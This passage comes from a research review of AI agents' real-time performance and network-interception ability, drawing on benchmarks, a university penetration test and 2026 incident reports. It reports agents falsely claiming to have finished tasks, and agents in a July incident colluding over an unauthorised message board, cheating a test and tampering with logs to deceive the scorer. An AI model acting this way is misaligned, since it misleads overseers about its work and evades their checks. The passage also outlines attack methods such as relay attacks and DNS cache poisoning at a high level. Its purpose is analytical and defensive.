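*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the name, tested 12 models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. The best success rate was 44% when the time models spent generating responses counted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested older models in a simulated smartphone. In one time-sensitive task, the model has to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, then order one if nobody replies within three minutes. Both groups also ran their tasks without counting generation time.

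| Study | Model | Success without delay | Success with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Froger and colleagues | GPT-5, high effort | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Froger and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7% | 8.1% |

Delay clearly matters a great deal, but it was not the only problem, because these models still failed between 30% and 73% of the tasks when thinking took no time.

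More reasoning can make agents worse at time-sensitive tasks. GPT-5's score on Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks fell from 5.2% with minimal reasoning to 0.0% with high reasoning, even though its overall Gaia2 score rose from 18.2% to 42.1%.

Tang and colleagues also ran something close to a direct test of faster models. They used a simulated clock on which a model that generates *n* tokens acts after a delay of

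Δ*t* = *n* ÷ *κ*

where *κ* is the number of tokens it may generate per simulated second. Raising *κ* has the same effect as speeding up the model without changing its answers. At 32 tokens per second and low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks. With no limit it completed 62%. Kimi-K3 rose from 22% to 60%. A much faster model would therefore do much better on these tasks, though it would still fail more than a third of them.

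The 27 human participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded at 72.0% of the games. The agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, and the best one succeeded at 31.7%. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. GPT-6 Astra did better despite being slower because acting quickly was not the main difficulty. These tasks had deadlines too, but they also had long, unfamiliar instructions, which people probably needed more time to understand.

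An agent can also learn to use its time better without becoming faster. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Frogger and Snake. After practising only in games that paused while it reasoned, the model scored 0.03 out of 1 in a version of Snake that advanced every 100 tokens. It scored 0.90 after training in games that kept running, gradually sped up and showed it new positions as it reasoned. The gain was smaller on a kind of Snake task it hadn't trained on, where it scored 0.73. At least in simple games, the sub-second limit in the 2025 explanation depends partly on what models have practised.

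The other half of the third cause, doing several things at once, has been tested less. Froger and colleagues normally allowed their agents one tool call per step. When they allowed several calls in parallel, the agents used less time and fewer tokens but didn't solve more tasks. Froger and colleagues conclude that the models, not the harness, limited performance. However, they add that some time-sensitive tasks require simultaneous actions that their standard harness can't fully support, so an agent's failure on those tasks is weak evidence about the model's ability.

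Delay may hurt agents more when they have to work with others. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark based on multiplayer shooting games, every model scored lower on average when the game ran in real time, and the largest drop came on the level where agents had to cooperate.

### Noticing that something has happened

A model receives no input between calls, and the harness controls when those calls happen. Even a fast model can't respond to an event until the harness calls it with information about that event.

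*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 tasks on imitation websites. A typical task asks the agent to watch a stock and tell the user when it reaches a certain price. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent has to keep waiting.

The researchers gave the same models one of two tools. One paused the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The other checked the page's text for changes once a second, used a model to judge whether any change met the agent's condition, and returned control to the agent when one did or when time ran out. With GPT-5.4, the page-watching tool raised the success rate from 68% to 75% and cut the median cost of a task from $1.17 to $0.23. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the success rate was 69% at a cost of $0.48 with the page-watching tool, and 56% at a cost of $4.65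 with the pause.

The more successful agent reacted more slowly. Its median reaction time in the longer tasks was 54.8 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for the agent that paused and looked again. In most failures with the pause tool, the agent gave up before the event happened, so responding sooner would not have helped. Sometimes it gave up even though the model had recognised that the event hadn't happened yet.

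The tool made almost no difference to the success rates of two weaker models, and GPT-5.4 did worse with it on tasks where the agent had to open messages or pages to find the information (50% with the tool, 60% without). Watching one page doesn't help an agent when the event appears on a different page.

A faster model could check its environment more often, which would make it somewhat easier to keep up with changes. Most of the benefit here came from ordinary software that monitored the environment. Huang and colleagues' monitoring component addressed the same need.

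### Keeping beliefs current

An agent may receive new information and fail to use it. Schneider and colleagues describe a "stale state problem", in which an agent keeps reasoning from an outdated observation. They tried showing the model each new position while it was still reasoning. In the version of Snake that moved every 200 tokens, this raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94. In the version that moved every 100 tokens, the score rose only from 0.54 to 0.57 until the researchers also increased the speed gradually during training. New information seems to help little when a model has no time to act on it or hasn't learned how to.

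In these games, a faster model's information would have less time to become outdated. But models also rely on outdated information when nothing changes while they compute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 everyday scenarios in which later information makes an earlier fact about a user obsolete. The models often accepted questions that assumed the old fact, and they had trouble recognizing that one change should cast doubt on related memories. The scenarios did not change while the models were reasoning, so slow reasoning could not have caused these errors.

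*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines a similar failure in agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers studied 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation. The agents typically formed a strong but wrong belief just after acting and kept it even after the observation contradicted it, a pattern the paper calls "belief inertia". Because the researchers selected only cases where this failure had occurred, the results don't show how often it happens.

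Both causes were present in one of Tang and colleagues' examples. An agent had closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but at 100 seconds an update reopened bookings for one of them. The agent received the new screen at 106 seconds, waited another ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking. The six-second delay didn't cause the error, because the agent still had time to close bookings again. The agent failed because it didn't use the information on the new screen.

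An agent also has to judge when information is too old to trust. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked people whether an assistant should reuse an earlier result or look it up again, and told them to consider how much time had passed and how quickly the subject changes. A stock price may need checking again within seconds, while a list of UN members can stay accurate for a year. An ARP entry falls somewhere in between, and even a model that responds in a millisecond would need to know that the entry can expire.

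### Checking that an action worked

Agents often report success after they have failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes.

When agents made false claims, they had usually already received the evidence against them. In an analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the final images each agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In these cases, the agents needed to compare the result with the goal, rather than get more information or respond faster.

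Checking individual actions helped only a little. When the software reported failed grasps and placements to the agent, the share of failed episodes that ended with the agent claiming success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but didn't increase the number of tasks completed. A robot can grasp and release all the objects as instructed and still leave them in the wrong arrangement.

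Requiring a check of the final result can help more. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that use computer-aided design software. In 22 of 156 attempts without an enforced check, the agent reported that it was done when the result was wrong. In two versions with enforced checks, this happened in 5 and 4 of 156 attempts.

The agent in the printer example checked that the printer was responding, but it would have had to test the printer again just before deleting the row to find out whether the deletion made the difference. A faster model would make this test quicker and leave less time for the fault to clear by itself, but the agent would still have to think of running the test.

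### A network that waits for the agent

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, built a benchmark in which agents plan, configure and repair networks. Its tasks look like a live network, and some run on emulated machines, but they follow the rule

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state of the network, *a*ₜ is the agent's action and *E* carries the action out. The network changes only when the agent acts. In the games that Schneider and colleagues used, the environment applies an empty action if the model isn't ready, and the snake or the traffic moves anyway.

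In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models on NetArena's routing repairs for 4,500 episodes in total. The emulated network has six computers in three groups, all connected through one router. Each episode starts with one or two faults, and the agent has up to ten turns of one command each to restore every connection.

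The models repaired between 18% and 77% of the networks. In 12 to 15% of the generated scenarios, the supposed fault broke nothing, so the network counted as repaired from the start. Without those scenarios, the range is 7% to 73%.

These repairs are easier than work on a live network because the benchmark removes most of the four demands. The network does not change while the model thinks, and there are no outside events to notice. Before every command, the model receives a complete, current table of which computers can reach each other. This keeps its information up to date and shows whether the last command restored a connection. Even routing speed is measured in the number of rounds an agent needs, not in seconds.

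Despite this help, even the best model failed to repair about a quarter of the networks that were actually broken. Delay can't explain those failures. The agents had to infer which setting was wrong from the connections it had broken, then choose a command to correct it. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do considerably better. GPT-5.1 did much better on CritBench's live devices, where timing mattered about as little.

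About half of the commands in the NetArena runs only inspected the network. Labarta and colleagues regard these as redundant because the agent already had the connectivity table, but that seems too strong, since the table lists which computers can't reach each other and not which address or route is at fault. Across the ten models, those that inspected more also tended to repair more networks (correlation 0.78). In NetArena, an inspection uses one of ten turns but no time. On a live network it would also take several seconds, during which the fault could change, so the models that inspect most might lose some of their lead.

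## What field tests and reported incidents show about interception

Interception appears only occasionally in reports of what testers and criminals did on real networks. Unlike an agent in a benchmark, which has to use the method the task calls for, testers and criminals can use anything that gets them in, so the reports reflect their choices as well as their abilities.

### Professionals and agents on a university network

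In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and several AI agents test a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers compared up to ten hours of work from each participant and scored every valid finding for severity and technical difficulty.

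The best agent system was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built themselves. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others that can work in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. A version using a mix of models came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Nine of the mixed-model version's 11 submissions (82%) were valid. A version running only on GPT-5 came seventh, with six valid submissions out of 11.

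Several of the professionals tried to intercept login attempts on Windows machines. Lin and colleagues don't say which ones, or whether any of them succeeded, and they describe no such attempt by an agent. But both people and agents reported weaknesses that matter mainly to someone who can get at the traffic. These are the clearest examples, with difficulty scored from 1 to 10:

| Weakness | Found by | Severity | Difficulty of detecting | Difficulty of exploiting |
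|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure protocols for looking up names | Professional 10 | Medium | 2 | 5 |
| File-sharing messages need not be signed | Professional 10 | High | 2 | 5 |
| Sensitive data sent unencrypted | Professional 10 | Medium | 2 | 7 |
| Several weaknesses in SSH | Professional 1 | Medium | 2 | 7 |
| Weak TLS encryption | Professional 1 | Low | 2 | 8 |
| Weak TLS settings and certificates | CyAgent with GPT-5 | Medium | 2 | 8 |
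| DNS servers open to cache poisoning | ARTEMIS, mixed models | Critical | 2 | 8 |

A detection score of 2 means that an ordinary vulnerability scanner can find the weakness. Making use of any of them is much harder.

The last row is the closest any agent came to interception. In cache poisoning, a DNS server accepts a false answer, stores it and repeats it to everyone who asks, so a single forgery could misdirect a whole department. The paper doesn't state whether ARTEMIS carried this out or only confirmed that the servers were vulnerable, but its scoring rules make a good guess possible. If *D* is the difficulty of detecting a weakness and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it, a participant earned *D* + *E* for a weakness they exploited and *D* − 0.2*E* for one they only confirmed. For ARTEMIS's nine valid findings, the *D* scores add up to 24 and the *E* scores to 34, and its total for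 difficulty was 41.2. The *E* scores of the findings it only confirmed must therefore add up to

(24 + 34 − 41.2) ÷ 1.2 = 14

ARTEMIS's two hardest findings, cache poisoning (8) and some outdated SSH services (6), add up to exactly 14. Other combinations also make 14, but if cache poisoning isn't one of the findings counted, ARTEMIS managed the hardest attack on its list and failed to exploit at least three easier weaknesses, so it almost certainly didn't poison anything. The finding still earned it 8.4 points, mostly for severity, and without them it would have come third.

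The same calculation for the tenth professional gives a total *E* score of 5 for the exploited findings. This total rules out the unencrypted data and allows at most one of the other two weaknesses in the table. It more probably came from two default passwords, which scored 3 and 2. The published findings therefore contain no clear case of a successful interception by a human or an agent.

### What the rules and the setting allowed

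The professionals' instructions permitted "nearly any action" that was not destructive, and told them to ask first if an action seemed likely to do more harm than good. The agents' instructions ruled out attacks that would disrupt normal use of the network. Neither set mentions interception. Some of the professionals tried it, so they evidently thought it was allowed, but a careful tester might hesitate to redirect the traffic of real students and staff. An agent told to avoid disruption could reasonably have left the DNS servers alone for the same reason.

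Every participant worked from a rented cloud computer that reached the university through a VPN, an encrypted link into a private network. ARP messages don't leave the local network, and a VPN of this kind usually doesn't make the distant computer part of that network. If this one didn't, nobody could have used ARP spoofing against the university's machines from those cloud computers.

The defences were also weaker than usual because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. This affected both people and agents, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but the study is a poor guide to what either could do against defenders trying to stop them.

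Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in a server with a modern web page, but none found it in an older server whose encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to connect. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server using a command-line program that skipped the certificate check. The check protects whoever is connecting, which here was the attacker, so skipping it did not defeat the protection.

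### Knowing what to do and managing to do it

Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about them. It found each one at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognizing a weakness, not exploiting it.

In research presented at the BSides 2026 security conference, Tarun Koyalwar tested models on 54 vulnerable web applications and examined each step they took (Underhill, 2026, *BSides 2026*). Models often identified the right weakness and how to attack it, but then failed because they sent a badly formed request or targeted the wrong machine, even after identifying the correct one earlier.

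The two results are probably compatible. Each of Koyalwar's targets was a single application known to have a flaw, so there was less to search, and mistakes in carrying out the attack would be easier to see. On a network of 8,000 machines, an agent can miss a weakness because it moved on too soon. Lin and colleagues saw ARTEMIS do this when it reported a minor fault in a remote-control device and overlooked a critical one.

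Interception looks more like Koyalwar's case. The agent in AutoPenBench got no further than finding its targets, even though interception had been identified as the task and a person was guiding the agent. But none of Koyalwar's targets involved interception, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Koyalwar also found that models sometimes succeeded by an unintended route, such as using a password left exposed in the test environment, and that ordinary scoring counted this as a success. An interception test could have the same flaw, because an agent that finds the password in a file can give the correct answer without capturing the password on the network.

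The harness can also determine the result before the model does anything. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (February 2025), the harness could not run interactive programs, and the model was instructed to avoid them. The study therefore never tested attacks that depended on such programs, and their absence from the results is not evidence about the model. ARTEMIS similarly struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through one, while ARTEMIS found it only with hints. In both studies, the agents couldn't operate some of the software that human testers use, which is a different problem from being unable to handle individual packets.

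### What officials and investigators reported in 2026

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, contains the clearest mention of interception by agents. ARTEX is an openly released agent system, distinct from ARTEMIS. Its developer said it was for authorized tests, but criminals have used it since at least August 2026 against banks, governments and many other targets. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents pursue it with little further help.

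The alert includes a relay attack among the methods these agents tried when moving between machines inside a network. In a relay attack, the attacker passes one machine's genuine login attempt to another, which then accepts the attacker as the user. The FBI classes this as "adversary-in-the-middle", another name for a man-in-the-middle attack. The alert describes the relay only as an attempt. It lists four methods and notes after the last one that security software blocked the attack, which could refer to all four or only to the last. If the note covers the relay, the failure is weak evidence about the agents' ability.

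On December 5, the FBI published an update, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). An executive order requires the FBI to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The update links the attackers' servers mostly to mapping websites and login systems, trying likely passwords on many accounts and checking which credentials work, and it doesn't list interception. The FBI also asks readers to consult the November alert, so the update doesn't withdraw that alert's mention of interception.

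Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on November 24. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's judgement that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the centre's examples, including passwords accidentally published with program code, default passwords, missing login checks and badly configured systems. Neither account mentions interception.

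In the best-known incident of the year, in July, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organization, found about the agents' behavior. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to deceive the scoring software into accepting it, including by tampering with logs. The methods Greenblatt highlights do not include interception.

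### Why a report may not mention interception

The simplest explanation is that the attackers didn't need to intercept traffic. Capturing a password in transit is pointless if the default password still works, and both versions of ARTEMIS found machines where it did. Most of the attacks that the FBI and the NCSC describe also begin at services open to the internet. An attacker on another continent can reach these services directly, but usually isn't in the path of anyone's traffic.

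A test's rules may forbid interception or make it seem unwise. Criminals aren't bound by these rules, but the software they use may still refuse. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code and another agent system refused to do the university test at all, while ARTEMIS accepted it using the same underlying models.

Eavesdropping and successful interception are also much harder for victims to notice than attacks that send large numbers of requests, so incident reports will tend to underrepresent them. The NCSC's description of agent attacks as noisy, and therefore easy to detect, applies to the high-volume attacks.

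Finally, investigators may know more than they publish. The FBI did not name the agencies attacked in the campaigns it described in December. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of the Hugging Face report, includes the investigators' assurance that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and were studying the agents' behaviour and cooperation rather than cataloguing network techniques.

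All this makes silence weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current agents can or can't intercept traffic, and that even if they can, nine incident reports in ten would not mention it. If they can't, no report would. After reading one silent report, that person should put the probability that agents can do it at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.47

which is hardly any change from 0.5. The figure of nine in ten is invented, but given how many easier routes the attackers had, the true one could well be higher.

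The field evidence is also ageing, since the agents in the university study used models from 2025. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reported on December 1, 2026 that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test had no deliberately planted flaw. This result doesn't show that the models can intercept traffic, but it would be unwise to assume they share the limits of the agents Lin and colleagues tested.

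### Other ways in

Defenders can take little reassurance from an agent's failure at interception. ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals without any reported interception, and according to the FBI, criminals using ARTEX took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. To stop such attacks, an organization will usually gain more from removing default passwords and closing unnecessary services than from further work against interception.

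Existing protections are still worth maintaining, even though few reports mention the attacks they prevent. Encryption is now nearly universal on the web, which may be one reason attackers look elsewhere. If defenders let these protections lapse, interception could become worthwhile again for both people and agents. Professionals still try interception, and the relay attempt in the FBI's alert suggests that agents do too.

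The remaining gaps are probably larger inside organizations than on the public web. The tenth professional found unencrypted data and unsigned file-sharing messages on a network with firewalls, regular scans and strict update rules. A scanner can detect these weaknesses, so defenders can look for them without waiting for an attack.

The FBI recommends replacing permanent passwords and keys for automated accounts with ones that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. A stolen key is then much less useful, whether the thief found it in published code or captured it on the network.
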